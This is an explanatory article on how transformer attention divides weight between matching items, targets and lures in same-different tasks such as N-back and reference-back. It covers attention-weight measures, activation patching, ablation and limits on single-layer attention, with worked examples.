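# How transformer attention distributes weight between matching and non-matching items in same-different tasks

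## What is a same-different task, and what does attention do in it?

A same-different task involves judging whether one of two or more items equals another. The items may be letters in a stream, coloured shapes in a picture or symbols stored under a name. Psychologists give these tasks to people, monkeys, crows and bees, and machine-learning researchers give them to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer relates items through attention, a mechanism by which each position in the input draws information from other positions, in shares that always sum to 1. To solve the task, a network has to divide those shares between the item it should compare, other items that happen to match, and items that do not.

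In a same-different task, the right answer depends on how the items relate, not on what they are. Two red squares are the same, and so are two blue circles, although the pairs have no colour or shape in common. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, describe sameness and difference as properties of a relationship, independent of the objects' features. They can apply to any kind of thing, including smells, sounds and ideas, as *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership* points out.

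This independence makes the task hard to learn from examples. Suppose a learner sees only the items A and B. The answer is "same" for AA and BB and "different" for AB and BA, so each item appears equally often under both answers and doesn't predict either one by itself. This is the exclusive-or problem. A network with one hidden layer can solve it, but as Cope and colleagues note, that solution won't necessarily work for C and D. Psychologists therefore rely on transfer tests, in which they train an animal on one set of stimuli and test it on another. Honeybees pass these tests. In the experiments that Cope and colleagues set out to model, bees encountered a sample at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze and then chose between a matching and a non-matching stimulus in its arms. They took 60 trials to learn the rule, compared with 3 for a simple association, and then chose correctly about 75% of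 the time, including on new stimuli. They could also transfer the rule from smells to visual patterns.

Same-different tasks interest machine learning researchers for similar reasons. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* that ordinary questions about a picture, such as whether two people are reading the same book, depend on same-different judgements. Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks can compute such relations independently of pixel-level features. Quite different algorithms can produce the same answers, so test scores alone cannot settle the question, and researchers also need to examine what happens inside the network.

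### Four versions of the task

A two-object discrimination task involves one comparison between two objects. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* describes the typical version in animal research, which presents two figures and two response keys, one for identical figures and one for non-identical ones. Lepori and colleagues built an equivalent task for vision transformers, which take images as input. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The correct answer is "same" for two red triangles and "different" for a red triangle and a blue one, since a difference in either property is enough. The researchers also shifted the objects at random and added noise, so two objects that count as the same may differ in their pixels.

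The N-back task presents items one after another and asks whether the current item (the query item) equals the one N places earlier (the target). Every other earlier item is a distractor. For N = 2, *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?* gives the stream t–d–m–d as a match, because another d stands two places before the last one, and t–h–m–d as a mismatch. The streams d–h–m–d and t–h–d–d are also mismatches, because the target is h, but each contains an earlier d, three places back in the first and one place back in the second. A distractor identical to the query item is called a lure. People respond more slowly and less accurately on trials that contain one.

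Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, adapted the N-back task for an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. Each sequence had 24 letters, with 8 match trials and 16 non-match trials, and the model had to reply "m" for a match and "-" otherwise. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used sequences of the same length, each with four lures. Unlike a person doing N-back, who has to hold the recent letters in memory and keep replacing them, a language model has the whole sequence in its input, so any failure must arise when it retrieves an earlier item or uses it.

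The reference-back task uses a rule about storage, instead of distance, to determine which earlier item participants compare. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the original version, in which participants see an X or an O in a red or blue frame and say whether it matches the letter in the last red frame. A letter in a red frame then becomes the new reference, while a letter in a blue frame only needs to be compared. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, extended the task to two categories, such as letters and symbols, each of which participants had to update and consult separately.

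Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, turned the two-category version into text. Each step names an instruction (Store or Ignore), a register (Reg0 or Reg1) and a symbol, and the model must predict whether the symbol is the "same" as the one held in that register or "different". Suppose the steps are Store Reg0 Sym5, Store Reg1 Sym3 and Ignore Reg0 Sym3. The correct answer at the third step is "different", because register 0 holds Sym5; the Sym3 in register 1 is a lure. Because the third instruction was Ignore, register 0 still holds Sym5, so the answer would be "same" if the next step gave Sym5 for register 0.

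Relational match-to-sample tests what *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls a relation between relations. In the version by Lepori and colleagues, an image holds two pairs of objects, and the model has to judge whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two judgements. Two red squares and two blue circles give "same", because the objects within each pair match. Two pairs of unlike objects also give "same", and one pair of each kind gives "different". Humans and chimpanzees succeed at tasks like this, though children under six struggle. Pigeons and several other species have not shown that they can do them.

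Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on a version of the task where a model can match either the relation between objects or the objects themselves. The researchers show the model two sample images with a nonsense label such as "XXX". Both samples have the same pattern, such as small-large-small in size. The model must then choose which of two further images is also an XXX. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern. The researchers score the choice as a preference, not as right or wrong.

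### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is commoner than the other. Take the mix of 8 match and 16 non-match trials that Gong and colleagues used. A model that answers "match" on 1 of the 8 and on 2 of the 16 is right on 15 trials out of 24, or 63%, although it gives that answer to matches and non-matches at exactly the same rate. Researchers therefore prefer sensitivity, written d', which comes from signal detection theory:

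d' = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of match trials on which the model answers "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-match trials on which it does so. Z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the model above, both rates are 0.125, so d' is 0, which means it performs at chance. A better model, with 6 hits out of 8 and 4 false alarms out of 16, has rates of 0.75 and 0.25. Their Z values are about 0.67 and −0.67, so d' is about 1.35. A more cautious model with rates of 0.50 and 0.09 has nearly the same d'. It differs in its criterion, its readiness to answer "match", which *The Perception of Similarity, Difference and Opposition* treats separately from sensitivity. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make Z infinite, so researchers adjust them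 slightly. *Task-induced functional brain connectivity*, for example, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2n), where n is the number of trials of that kind.

The d' score does not show which non-match trials produced the false alarms. If four of the 16 non-match trials contain lures, the better model's four false alarms could all fall on those or be scattered over the other twelve, and d' would be the same. Gong therefore reports false alarms on lures separately from those on other non-match trials.

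### How a head divides its weight

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single letters in text, and square patches in images. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then uses these vectors to compute an update, which it adds to the vector at every position. After any layer, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A standard layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Information about an earlier letter can therefore reach the query item's position only through attention.

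Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel. The original transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight per layer. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, using matrices that the network learned in training: a query, a key and a value. (The query vector exists at every position and is not the same thing as the query item, which is the item under judgement.) The head scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key, and then turns the scores into attention weights:

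a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all positions j, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Another learned matrix converts this output into a vector of the right length for the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

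Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In the original model d was 64, so unscaled scores would typically be about 8 in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make the softmax's gradients too small for training.

Typical language models also apply a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight 0. The attention sum for position i therefore runs only over positions j ≤ i (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), so an N-back model can draw only on the query item and the letters before it. Vision transformers normally have no such mask, so each of two objects in an image can draw on the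 other.

If three positions have scores of 3, 0 and 0 after the division by √d, their exponentials are about 20.09, 1 and 1. These sum to 22.09, so the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the output is mostly the first item's value vector, plus a little of the other two. If the second score is also 3, the weights become about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so the first item loses almost half its weight although its own score has not changed. If all three scores are 0, each position gets a third. The weights always sum to 1, so a head still distributes its full weight when no item matches.

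### The target and the matching item

A head in a same-different task might select the target, the item that the task designates for comparison, whatever that item turns out to be. It might instead select any earlier item that equals the query item, wherever it stands. In the 2-back streams above, where the last d is the query item, the two policies lead to these places:

| Stream | Target | Earlier item equal to the query item | Correct answer |
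|---|---|---|---|
| t–d–m–d | d, two back | d, two back | same |
| t–h–m–d | h, two back | none | different |
| d–h–m–d | h, two back | d, three back | different |
| t–h–d–d | h, two back | d, one back | different |

On a match trial, both policies select the same item unless another copy of the letter appears elsewhere in the stream, so heavy weight on the target fits either policy. Non-match trials distinguish them. In the second row, a head that selects the target still puts its weight on h, while a head that selects equal items has none to select and must spread its weight over something else. On a lure trial, the head that selects equal items puts its weight on the lure.

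Selecting the target, the item two places back, requires a position term in the attention score, which depends on how far apart two items are, while selecting equal items requires a content term, which depends on what the items are. A trained head can combine the two terms. The two policies leave different work for the rest of the network. A head that selects the target copies the letter at that place, which the network must then compare with the query item. A head that selects equal items has in effect already made the comparison, but the network must still check whether the item it found was in the right place.

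In the reference-back task, the target is identified by a register name instead of by distance, and it is whatever the model last stored under that name. Soni and colleagues calculated that simply searching for a matching item, and answering "same" whenever an earlier step stored the same symbol in the same register, is right 80% of the time on their sequences. Always giving the more common answer is right 66% of the time. The matching rule fails when a later symbol has replaced the stored one, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has found the target.

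Two-object discrimination has no lures, because the only other object is the target whether or not it matches. An object's attention weight is split between the other object, its own patches and the background, and this split can vary. Relational match-to-sample requires comparing relations, which no single object contains. The network must compute "same" or "different" for each pair and add the result to the residual stream before a later head can use it.

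## How is attention to the target measured, and how is its effect tested?

A head that processes a sequence of 24 letters produces 300 attention weights, because each position gives a weight to itself and to every earlier position. Researchers reduce these to a single number that describes how much weight goes to the target. Different measures can give opposite impressions of the same head. None of them shows whether the model's answer depends on the head, so researchers test this by changing what the head does and running the model again.

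### Measuring the weight on the target

Take the 2-back stream k–d–h–m–d, in which the last d is the query item, h is the target and the earlier d is a lure. The correct answer is "different". In Gong's prompts, the correct answer to each earlier letter follows it as a separate token. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the prompt has only one such answer, after h, and that a head can put weight on just six tokens:

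| Token | Weight | Weight without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.50 | – |
| k, four back | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| d, three back (lure) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| h, two back (target) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Answer after h | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| m, one back | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Heads in language models often put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. The last column excludes that token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1.

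The simplest measure is a_it, the attention weight from the query item at position i to the target's own token at position t. Here it is 0.20. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, used this measure for small transformers in which every letter is one token, and compared it with the model's accuracy at each position. In a language model, the weight on a single token may be too narrow a measure, because earlier layers can copy a letter's identity to the tokens after it, and a later head can then read the letter from there. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the reference-back study by Soni and colleagues, found that the first layer gathered the information about each step at the position of its symbol, and again at the position of its answer.

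Attention mass allows for this by adding up the weights on all the tokens of an item:

M_i(T) = Σ_{j∈T} a_ij

T is the set of the target's tokens. The target's mass is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is its share of the head's total weight. If the first token is excluded, the mass is 0.50, which is the target's share of the weight on the items. Mass is biased towards items with more tokens. The target has 2.5 times the lure's mass, but it has two tokens and the lure has one, so its weight per token is only 1.25 times as high.

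The number of tokens matters even more when researchers want to know whether a head prefers items that equal the query item. They then compare the mass on all equal items with the mass on all different ones, either in total or per token:

M_same = Σ_{j: x_j = x_i} a_ij and m_same = M_same / n_same

Here x_j is the item to which token j belongs and n_same is the number of tokens in equal items. M_diff and m_diff are defined the same way for different items. In the example, the head has no preference, even though M_diff (0.40) is four times M_same (0.10). The different items have four tokens between them, so the weight per token is 0.10 in both groups. The totals can also hide a real preference. A head that gives 0.24 to one equal item and 0.04 to each of 19 different items favours the equal item six to one, although 76% of its weight goes to the different items.

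Another measure subtracts the average weight on the alternatives from the weight on the target:

S_i = a_it − (1/|D|) Σ_{j∈D} a_ij

D is the set of distractors. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, call this difference "induction strength". They used it to test whether a head finds the one labelled example in the input that matches the current question. With letter tokens only, the example gives 0.20 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.12. A head with uniform weights scores 0 at any sequence length, which makes the measure easy to interpret. But because it averages over distractors, it can miss one that gets more weight than the target. If the lure had a weight of 0.25 and k and m had none, the strength would still be about 0.12. A head with a low score can still be important. In the model of Geerts and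 colleagues, the second-layer head whose removal did the most damage had a low induction strength.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, averaged the target weight over a whole sequence. Their models had to answer in sentences such as "d and h are different", so the letter that the model had retrieved appeared in its answer. For each trial, layer and head, they took the weight from every retrieved letter r to its correct source s(r), N places back in the stream, and calculated the mean retrieval attention:

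MRAT = (1/R) Σ_r a_{r,s(r)}

R is the number of retrieved letters. A high value means that one head attends strongly to the right source throughout the sequence. A middling value is ambiguous, because a head that puts 0.80 of its attention on the source half the time and none otherwise has the same mean as one that always puts 0.40 on it. A model's highest value can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. On the 2-back task, Llama 3.1 70B retrieved the right letter in 99% of cases, but its highest mean retrieval attention was 8.5%. Qwen 1.5 14B was right in 9% of cases, and its highest value was 39%. Hu and Lewis could not explain why attention in the Llama models was so diffuse.

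Gong used a yes-or-no rule instead. Each letter stands on a line of its own with its answer and a line break. The researcher sums the weights on each line and averages them over the five most important heads. These heads "locate" the target if

M(target line) ≥ M(line before) and M(line after)

In the example, the target's line receives 0.25 of the attention and its neighbours, d and m, receive 0.10 each, so the head locates the target. Dropping the first token doesn't change this result, because the rule depends only on the order of the three masses. The rule can be applied to single trials, including those the model got wrong. But it treats masses of 0.25 and 0.10 the same as 0.011 and 0.010, and it doesn't include lures further away. If the three masses were in random order, the rule would count the target as located a third of the time. In GPT-2 Large, the top heads attended to none of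 the three lines, and Gong excluded that model from the results summary.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight, regardless of where the target is:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 if one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, if all weights are equal. The example has an entropy of about 1.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible ln 6 = 1.79, about the same as equal weights on four tokens. Without the first token, the entropy is 1.47 out of a possible ln 5 = 1.61, so the same head looks closer to uniform. Exchanging the weights of the target and the lure would leave the entropy unchanged, so low entropy is not evidence that a head attends mainly to the target.

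Gong and Zhang added up the entropies of all 24 rows of the attention matrix. Long rows dominate the sum because a row's maximum possible entropy grows from 0 in the first row to 3.18 in the last. The sum also includes the first N rows, which have no target.

Images need a different measure, since an object may cover several patches and each of them has its own attention weights. Lepori and colleagues calculated how much of an object's attention leaves the object:

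g_o = (weight from the patches of object o to patches outside o) / (all weight from the patches of o)

score = average over images of max(g_1, g_2)

The researchers left out the CLS token, which a vision transformer uses to collect information about the whole image. If the patches of one object give 30% of their weight to patches outside it, and those of the other object give 60%, the head's score for that image is the larger value, 0.60. The researchers averaged each head's scores over 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. They called heads with scores near 0 local and those with scores near 1 global.

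A global head may not be comparing the objects, because attention to background patches also counts as attention outside the object. Lepori and colleagues included the background on purpose because their models often moved information about objects into it, and they reported attention to the other object and to the background separately. The score also depends heavily on object size. In most of their models, each object covers exactly four patches. If an image has 196 patches, a head with uniform weights sends 192/196 of each object's attention outside it and scores 0.98, even though it has no preference for the other object.

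### Choices that change the result

The uniform baseline matters for text too. Under a causal mask, uniform attention gives each token a weight of 1/i at position i, which is 0.20 at the fifth position and about 0.04 at the 24th. A target weight of 0.20 therefore equals the uniform level at the fifth position but is almost five times that level at the 24th. In the worked example, the baseline for the target's two tokens is 2/6 = 0.33, so a mass of 0.25 is below it. Excluding the first token raises the baseline to 2/5 = 0.40 and the mass to 0.50, which puts the mass above the baseline. Anyone who reports such a comparison therefore has to say whether the first token was included.

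The researcher also has to choose which position to read the weights from. A language model predicts each token at the position before it. In Gong's format, the answer directly follows the query letter, so the model predicts the answer at that letter. When the model answers in a sentence, it retrieves the earlier letter at one position and chooses "identical" or "different" a few tokens later, and the same head can have quite different weights at the two positions.

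If a researcher searches a large model for the head with the most weight on the target, some head will score well by chance, and the maximum rises with the number of heads. Lepori and colleagues plot the highest value among 12 heads in each layer for each kind of attention. A high point shows that the layer contains at least one head with strong attention of that kind, and the highest values for two kinds may come from different heads. Gong ranked heads by their effect on the answer and only then measured their attention, which avoids selecting heads by the quantity being measured. It also helps to select and evaluate heads on separate data, as Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) did in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*.

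Averaging over heads can hide a head that attends strongly to the target. If one head puts 0.80 of its attention on the target and four others put none there, the mean is 0.16, which matches none of the five heads. Averaging over layers causes the same problem when an early layer gathers information about each item and a later layer compares the items.

Pooling match and non-match trials causes a more serious problem in same-different tasks, because a head that attends to equal items finds the target only when it matches. In Gong's language models, the top heads located the target on about 90% of correctly answered match trials and 25% of correctly answered non-match trials. With 8 match and 16 non-match trials per sequence, a pooled figure would be about 47%, which could easily be mistaken for imprecise attention even though the heads consistently attend to equal items. Correct and wrong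 answers also need separating, since an average over mostly correct trials can't show where the weight went on the errors.

### Building a minimal pair

Most causal tests start from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect. The difference determines what the test can detect. Three pairs for the 2-back task show this:

| Streams | Correct answers | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| t–d–m–d and t–h–m–d | same, different | The target letter |
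| t–d–m–d and d–t–m–d | same, different | The place of the matching letter |
| d–h–m–d and t–h–m–d | different, different | The presence of a lure |

In the top pair, only one stream repeats a letter, so a head that detects any repeated letter will seem to encode the answer. In the middle pair, both streams contain an earlier d, so a head that detects only the repetition can't distinguish them. In the bottom pair, the correct answer is "different" for both streams, so the researcher measures how far the lure shifts the model's answer towards "same".

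Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Swapping the roles of the two names still leaves one name repeated. The test can find the components that depend on a name occurring twice only if the repetition is removed, which replacing one "John" with "Alice" does.

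The two inputs must have the same number of tokens, or their positions won't correspond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore restricts patching to replaced or misspelled words and excludes pairs with different token counts. For the N-back task, Gong checked that each letter and each answer was a single token in every model.

Some researchers add random noise to the vector of the key token instead of replacing the token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against adding noise because it can put the model in a state that no real input produces. In GPT-2 small, one head normally attends from the second copy of a name to the first and signals the repetition. With noise added, this attention pattern largely disappeared, and the patching results wrongly suggested that the head hurt the model's performance.

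### Patching a head

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another. For the pair t–d–m–d and t–h–m–d, the procedure for a single head is as follows:

1. Run the model on t–d–m–d, the "clean" input, and save the head's output.
2. Run it on t–h–m–d, the "corrupted" input, and record its preference for "match" over "no match".
3. Run it on t–h–m–d again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
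4. Calculate how much of the clean preference has returned.

The usual measure of preference is the logit difference (LD), the model's raw score for "match" minus its raw score for "no match". The recovered fraction is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, patching the head has restored (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 of the gap. The researcher repeats this for every head and ranks the heads by the fraction restored. The fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, so Gong recorded no value for gaps below 0.1.

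Using the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference can change which heads the search finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens in the task with names, they found both of the heads known to work against the right answer using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

The direction of the copying also determines what is tested. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does nothing. Some models have backup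 heads that take over part of the work when the usual head fails, so testing the usual head alone underestimates its contribution.

Patching a head's whole output changes both where it puts its weight and what it reads there. Wu and colleagues separated the two. Write α for a head's attention weights and V for its value vectors, so that its output is αV. With subscripts for the run from which each comes, the two patches into run 2 are

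pattern patch: α₁V₂ and output patch: α₁V₁

The researchers used models that follow links between the nodes of a graph. In run 1, the model had to follow the link C→D. In run 2, it had to follow A→B, but the input also contained C→E. Copying only the head's attention weights from run 1 into run 2 (a pattern patch) should make the head attend to C's link and read E. Copying the head's whole output (an output patch) should bring over D. The models answered E in 78% of cases after the pattern patch and D in 81% after the output patch.

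The same method could test lure errors. Suppose a model wrongly answers "same" to d–t–m–d because a head puts its weight on the first d. Replacing the head's weights with those from t–d–m–d, where the matching letter is two back, would direct the head to t. If the answer then changes to "different", the error came from where the head put its weight.

### Patching only the keys or the queries

Path patching limits a change to the route from one component to another, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. Soni and colleagues used path patching on their two-layer reference-back models, with first-layer heads as senders and second-layer heads as receivers. This let them change the second layer's keys, which belong to the stored items, without changing its queries, which belong to the current step.

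In the sequence Store Reg0 Sym3, Store Reg0 Sym5, Ignore Reg0 Sym3, the correct answer at the third step is "different", because register 0 holds Sym5. If the second instruction were Ignore, the register would still hold Sym3 and the answer would be "same". To test the keys, the researcher runs both versions and replaces the second step's keys in the Store version with those from the Ignore version. The queries, values and all other keys stay unchanged. If the attention weight moves from the second step to the first and the answer becomes "same", the keys carry the information about whether an item was stored.

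To test the queries, the researcher changes the register named in the current step and patches only the query vector at the position where the model predicts the answer. The attention weight should then move to the item stored under the other register. Soni and colleagues scored both tests as the share of inputs on which the answer changed as expected, so that models with different logit scales could be compared.

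*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a related method that needs no minimal pair. It replaces the vector on one query, key or value connection at a time with its average over a batch of inputs, then measures how much the model's predictions change. This measures how much a connection matters, but not whether it pushes the answer towards "same" or "different".

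### Ablation and temperature

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head. Setting the head's output to zero is the crudest method, since later layers may never normally receive that value. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many trials, which preserves the head's usual contribution while removing information about the current trial.

Gong ablated the ten most important heads by replacing their outputs, and did the same to ten random heads from the same layers to check whether any damage of that size would lower d'. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, ablating the top heads at N = 2 lowered d' by 1.71, but ablating random heads lowered it by 1.08, so much of the damage was not specific to the top heads. Gong also reset the threshold for answering "match" after each intervention, because an ablation can also shift the model's criterion.

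Changing the softmax temperature tests whether a head spreads its weight too widely. The researcher divides the attention scores s_ij by a number τ before the softmax:

a_ij(τ) = softmax_j(s_ij / τ)

A τ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a τ above 1 flattens it. If imprecise attention causes the errors, sharpening should raise d'. But sharpening adds weight to whichever token already has the most, which may not be the target. In the worked example, setting τ = 0.5 squares each weight and then rescales it. The first token rises from 0.50 to 0.79 and the target's mass falls from 0.25 to 0.13, although the target letter now has four times the weight of the lure instead of twice. With τ = 2, the target's mass rises to 0.30. A temperature test is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also measures the change in the target's mass.

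### A procedure for a new model

1. Generate sequences with lures, and set some aside for choosing heads and thresholds. Build minimal pairs with equal token counts, including one that moves the matching letter without removing it.
2. Find the position at which the model predicts its answer, and read the attention weights there.
3. Rank all heads by the fraction of the logit-difference gap that each restores when patched.
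4. On new sequences, record the top heads' mass on the target, the lures, the other items and the first token, with the uniform baseline for each. Keep the values for single heads and trials.
5. Separate match from non-match trials and correct from wrong answers, with false alarms on lures as a group of their own.
6. Patch the attention weights alone, then the keys or queries alone, to find out which part of the head's activity changes the answer.
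7. Replace the top heads' outputs with their means, do the same to equally many random heads from the same layers, and compare the changes in d'.
8. Sharpen and flatten the top heads, and check the target's mass at each temperature before interpreting any change in d'.

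## How can a single attention layer tell a match from a non-match?

A transformer with one attention layer and almost nothing else can learn the N-back task. The layer takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the letters so far, and a linear readout turns this average into a single number, which the model compares with a threshold. If there is no residual stream or feed-forward block, only the attention layer can compare two letters. The attention weights must then change when the current letter equals the target. If the model always attended to the same positions, however precisely, the readout could not tell whether the letters were equal.

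### Why fixed weights cannot detect equality

Suppose that a head always puts half of its weight on the query item x and half on the target y. Its output is half of x's value vector plus half of y's, so every linear readout of it has the form

r(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)

where g depends only on the query item and h only on the target. With two letters, A and B, there are two possible matches and two possible non-matches, and their readouts have the same sum:

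r(A, A) + r(B, B) = g(A) + h(A) + g(B) + h(B) = r(A, B) + r(B, A)

To separate matches from non-matches, a threshold θ would need both matches on one side and both non-matches on the other. The sum of the two match scores and the sum of the two non-match scores would then fall on opposite sides of 2θ, which is impossible because the sums are equal. For example, if g(A) = 3, g(B) = 1, h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 5, the matches score 5 and 6 and the non-matches score 8 and 3, so both sums are 11. This is the exclusive-or problem again. Longer vectors or a different split of the weight would change g and h, but the two sums would still be equal.

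Gong turned this argument into a bound. Let a_i be the weights on a given trial, ā any fixed set of weights, and u_max the most that any item can add to the readout per unit of weight. The average readouts on match and non-match trials then differ by at most

u_max (E_match ‖a_i − ā‖₁ + E_non-match ‖a_i − ā‖₁)

where ‖a_i − ā‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights and E is an average over trials. If the weights never respond to the letters, ā can be equal to them and the bound is 0. This holds for sequences that treat all letters alike, as Gong's do. It concerns only the averages, so a threshold could still pick up a slight difference in how much the readout varies. On a match trial, for instance, the same letter contributes twice, which can make extreme readouts more common.

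A single head can't tell a match from a non-match if each attention score depends on only one letter, even if its weights respond to the letters. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, studied a layer that attends to a string of bits from a fixed question-mark token at the end. The query vector is the same for every string, so the score of each position depends only on the bit there. The readout of one head is a fraction s/d, where s and d are each sums of terms that depend on one bit. Since d is always positive, the fraction has the same sign as s, and s has the additive form that cannot separate matches from non-matches. One head therefore can't tell whether two bits are equal, however long its vectors or precise its arithmetic.

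Two heads can. Their combined readout, s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂, has the same sign as s₁d₂ + s₂d₁, which multiplies terms from different bits. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the denominators are c + 1 and c + 2, where c is the number of 1s in the string. One readout of this kind is

4 + 15/(c + 1) − 35/(c + 2)

It equals 1.5 for two 0s, about −0.17 for one 0 and one 1, and 0.25 for two 1s, so it is positive exactly when the bits are equal. More generally, k heads can compute whether a string of k bits has an odd number of 1s, but not for k + 1 bits.

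The extra heads help only because softmax divides by a total that depends on the input. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, analysed layers that replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Their models had to distinguish the pattern AAB from the pattern ABB, whatever the letters. Without a shared denominator, each letter adds its own term to the output at the final token, and more heads only add more such terms. AAB and BBA, which have the first pattern, together contain the same letters in each position as ABB and BAA, which have the second. The readouts of the two pairs therefore have equal sums, so no threshold separates the patterns. In the experiments, one-layer models did no better than guessing.

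The N-back task avoids this limit because the query item is one of the two letters to be compared. The query vector depends on the current letter and the key on an earlier one, so their dot product can depend on whether the letters are equal. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved that one layer with one head can solve a related task called Match2. For each number in a list, the model must determine whether the list contains a partner, meaning a number that sums with it to a multiple of M. Their layer uses a variant of attention that gives weight only to keys close to the query. They trained an ordinary softmax layer on lists of 32 numbers with M = 37, converted it to this variant and obtained a version that made no errors. But the partner's position doesn't matter in Match2, whereas an N-back model also has to reject lures, which requires combining content with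 position.

### How equality changes the weights

In a one-layer model, the attention score simply adds the position term p to the content term c:

s_ij = p(i − j) + c(x_i, x_j)

Suppose that an item gets 2 points for being the same letter as the query item and 1 point for standing two places back. To keep the example small, ignore the weight that the query item puts on itself. The three 2-back streams then give these scores and weights:

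| Stream | Three back | Target, two back | One back |
|---|---|---|---|
| t–d–m–d (match) | t: score 0, weight 0.05 | d: score 3, weight 0.91 | m: score 0, weight 0.05 |
| t–h–m–d (non-match) | t: score 0, weight 0.21 | h: score 1, weight 0.58 | m: score 0, weight 0.21 |
| d–h–m–d (lure) | d: score 2, weight 0.67 | h: score 1, weight 0.24 | m: score 0, weight 0.09 |

The target is in the same place in all three streams, but its weight is 0.91 when it matches, 0.58 when it doesn't, and 0.24 when the matching letter is elsewhere. A readout with direct access to this weight would separate the match from both non-matches with a threshold of 0.75.

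But the readout depends only on the weighted average of the value vectors. Let u_j be the amount that the item at position j adds to the readout per unit of weight. If u_j is 1 everywhere, the readout is always 1, however attention shifts, because the weights sum to 1. Values that differ only by letter don't help on average either, if the content term depends only on whether two letters are equal, since every letter is equally common on both kinds of trial. The values have to differ between positions. With u_j = 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the readout is 0.91 for the match, 0.58 for the plain non-match and 0.24 for the lure. With u_j = 1 at both the target and the item three back, the readouts are 0.95, 0.79 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.85 then separates the match from the plain non-match but misclassifies the lure as a match.

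In a running stream, the values can't single out the target for every query. The second letter is the target when the fourth arrives and a distractor when the third or fifth does, but its value vector is the same each time. The model therefore needs a compromise, such as giving the first position a distinctive value and shifting weight to it from the target on non-match trials. This would still cause errors when the first letter matched the query item.

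A head can also signal a match by giving the matching item less weight. If the content term is −2 instead of 2, the target's score on the match trial is −1 and its weight is only 0.16, compared with 0.58 on the plain non-match trial and 0.71 on the lure trial. The readout can then use a low target weight as evidence for "match". A readout can work whichever trial type has the higher weight, as long as the weights differ.

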